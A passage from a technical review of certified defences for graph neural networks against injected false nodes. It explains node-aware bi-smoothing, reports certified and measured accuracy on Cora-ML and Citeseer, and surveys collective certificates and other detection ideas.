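A certificate avoids this uncertainty, because it covers every attack within its budget, including attacks that nobody has invented. Lai and colleagues obtain one with a method they call node-aware bi-smoothing. For an evasion attack, it works as follows:

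1. Make 100,000 random copies of the incoming graph. In each copy, remove every edge with probability $p_e$, and delete every node with probability $p_n$ by cutting all its edges.
2. Classify the target node in every copy, using a model that trained on graphs with similar random deletions.
3. Output the label with the most votes, or abstain if the vote is too close.

An injected node is harmless in any copy where it has lost all its edges. This happens if the deletion step selects the node itself, or if each of its edges disappears, either directly or because the honest node at the other end goes. For $\rho$ injected nodes with $\tau$ edges each, the probability that all of them become harmless is

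$$\tilde p = \big(p_n + (1 - p_n)(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{\tau}\big)^{\rho}$$

The proof assumes the worst about the remaining copies, namely that they all vote for the runner-up. If the leading label had a share $p_A$ of the votes on the clean graph and the runner-up had $p_B$, the attack can lower the leader's share to no less than $\tilde p\,p_A$ and raise the runner-up's to no more than $\tilde p\,p_B + 1 - \tilde p$. The label therefore cannot change if

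$$\tilde p\,(p_A - p_B + 1) > 1$$

Since $p_A - p_B$ is at most 1, a certificate is possible only if $\tilde p$ is above one half. The vote shares are estimated from random copies, so Lai and colleagues use a lower bound for $p_A$ and an upper bound for $p_B$, with a permitted error probability of 1%.

Suppose the attacker injects ten nodes with five edges each. With $p_n = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.8$, $\tilde p$ is about 0.91, and the method certifies any node whose leading label is just over 10 percentage points ahead. If the method deleted only edges, again with $p_e = 0.8$, it would have to delete all 50 false edges separately. The probability of that is about 0.00001, so the method could not certify anything.

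Deletion on this scale removes almost all of the graph. In the example, each honest edge survives in 0.2% of the copies. A paper with six links has at least one neighbour in about 1% of them, so nearly every vote depends on the paper's own features alone.

### Certified accuracy and its price

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and for which it can prove that no attack within the budget changes the label. These are Lai and colleagues' best results under evasion, over several choices of $p_n$ and $p_e$:

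| Graph | Edges per false node | Clean accuracy | Certified, 3 false nodes | Certified, 10 false nodes | Features-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 5 | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 69.1% |
| Cora-ML | 10 | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Citeseer | 5 | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Citeseer | 10 | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.0% |

Almost every correct prediction was certified against ten false nodes, whatever their features. Deleting only edges gave higher clean accuracy, 80.9% on Cora-ML and 70.5% on Citeseer, but could not certify any node against even three false nodes.

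The features-only column gives the accuracy of a classifier that is already guaranteed under evasion. With five edges per false node, the smoothed model's certified accuracy is 3.8 points above this baseline on Cora-ML and 0.6 points above it on Citeseer. Lai and colleagues' undefended GCN scored 81.6% on the clean Cora-ML graph and 70.0% on the clean Citeseer graph, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points and 3 points respectively.

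The guarantee is more valuable against poisoning, where false nodes can enter the training set and harm a features-only classifier too. In this setting, the method trains a new model on every random copy, so Lai and colleagues used 1,000 copies instead of 100,000. The variant that certified the most nodes does not let a copy vote on a node that has lost all its edges. It scored 81.9% on clean Cora-ML and, with five edges per false node, certified 66.6% of the test nodes against three false nodes and 55.4% against ten. On Citeseer, it scored 71.7% on clean data and certified 42.8% of the test nodes against ten false nodes.

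The variant's proof also assumes that the attacker at most doubles any node's number of links, so a paper with one citation link could receive only one false neighbour. Chen and colleagues' targeted attacks on Aminer could give each target about as many false neighbours as an average node has real ones, which would probably exceed this limit for some targets.

The same approach can protect recommender systems. On a set of film ratings from 943 users, Lai and colleagues' smoothed recommender had a clean precision of 20.9% when suggesting ten films to each user. Its certified precision was 8.1% against three fake users and 1.8% against ten, with ten ratings per fake user.

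### Proved and measured accuracy

Lai and colleagues also measured accuracy after a similarity-preserving poisoning attack, with up to 50 false nodes and five edges for each. The table compares two versions of their method on Cora-ML. Version A deletes 90% of nodes and omits votes for isolated ones, while version B deletes 70% and keeps all votes. Both delete 10% of edges:

| False nodes | GCN, measured | GNNGuard, measured | A, measured | A, proved | B, measured | B, proved |
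|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 79.2% | 78.4% | – | 81.4% | – |
| 10 | 81.5% | 78.8% | 77.8% | 53.3% | 81.4% | 0% |
| 30 | 81.5% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 30.0% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% | 2.1% | 80.8% | 0% |

Worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy, the lower limit, and measured accuracy, the upper limit. Certified accuracy can be too low because the proof may allow for more harm than any real attack can do. With ten false nodes, version A's worst-case accuracy is between 53.3% and 77.8%. With 50, it is between 2.1% and 76.2%.

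With 50 false nodes, Version B has the best measured accuracy in the table, but it has no guarantee even against ten, because the probability that all ten lose their edges is only about 7%. GNNGuard has no guarantee either, and in this test it is less accurate than the undefended GCN at every budget. The attack was weak, however, and even 50 false nodes lowered the GCN's accuracy by only about five points, so the test gives little indication of how any of these models would do against a stronger attacker.

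A defender could use a guarded network as the base classifier in the vote. The proof holds for any classifier in which isolated nodes have no effect on the others, and a guard that reweights or removes edges meets this condition. Lai and colleagues used an ordinary GCN for node classification, so whether a guard would raise the certified accuracy still needs testing. It might have little effect, because nearly all edges are already gone from each copy.

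### Certifying many nodes at once

The certificates above cover each node separately, which overstates what an attacker can do. They allow a different worst-case graph for each node, but a real attacker has to harm all the targets with the same injected nodes.

Suppose an attacker can add one false node with one edge, which can change the label of any one of 100 papers but affects no others. No paper can be certified individually, because the attacker could choose any of them, but at least 99 will keep their labels.

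*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) uses this idea to certify a whole set of nodes. It calculates an upper limit on how many of their labels one attacked graph can change, which guarantees that the rest stay the same. Calculating this limit exactly is a quadratic problem with yes-or-no variables. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The paper replaces it with a linear program that can be solved efficiently. The linear program allows more attacks than a real attacker could carry out, so the limit may be higher than necessary but remains valid.

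The paper reports significantly higher certified ratios than earlier methods, and guarantees against larger attacks. A collective certificate suits a defender who cares about overall accuracy, such as the operator of a large paper index. It is less useful for protecting a single account, because it guarantees how many labels will stay unchanged under attack but not which ones.

### Looking for other signs of injection

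Chen and colleagues suggest that a guard could use outlier detection instead of similarity to find false nodes or edges, though they did not test this. A node's number of edges is an obvious sign to check. One of their attacks, AGIA, includes a penalty that pushes each false node towards its maximum number of edges, which is 20 on Cora and 100 on Arxiv. The average node has about 4 edges on Cora and 14 on Arxiv. An attacker can avoid this check by giving each false node fewer edges, but then needs more false nodes to reach the same number of targets.

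In citation graphs whose nodes contain text, a language model could read two linked papers and judge whether one would plausibly cite the other. Lei and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect this check to help, because their more readable false papers did less harm than the incoherent ones. An adaptive attacker could write text to convince the language model, so the test procedure for guards applies to this check too.

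Other defences act on the classifier or its output. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) presents RobustCRF, which adjusts a trained model's predictions at inference time, on the assumption that graphs close to the input should receive similar predictions. RobustCRF works with any GNN and needs no retraining, so a defender could easily add it to a guarded model. It may be less effective against injection, because graphs that differ only slightly from an attacked graph still contain most of the injected nodes.

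Abbahaddou also describes GCORN, a GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal during training, which limits how much they can amplify a change in the input. It is designed to resist attacks on the features of existing nodes. Like FLAG, it might also reduce the effect of a false neighbour that gets past the guard, but a defender would need to test this under node injection and measure any loss of accuracy on clean data.
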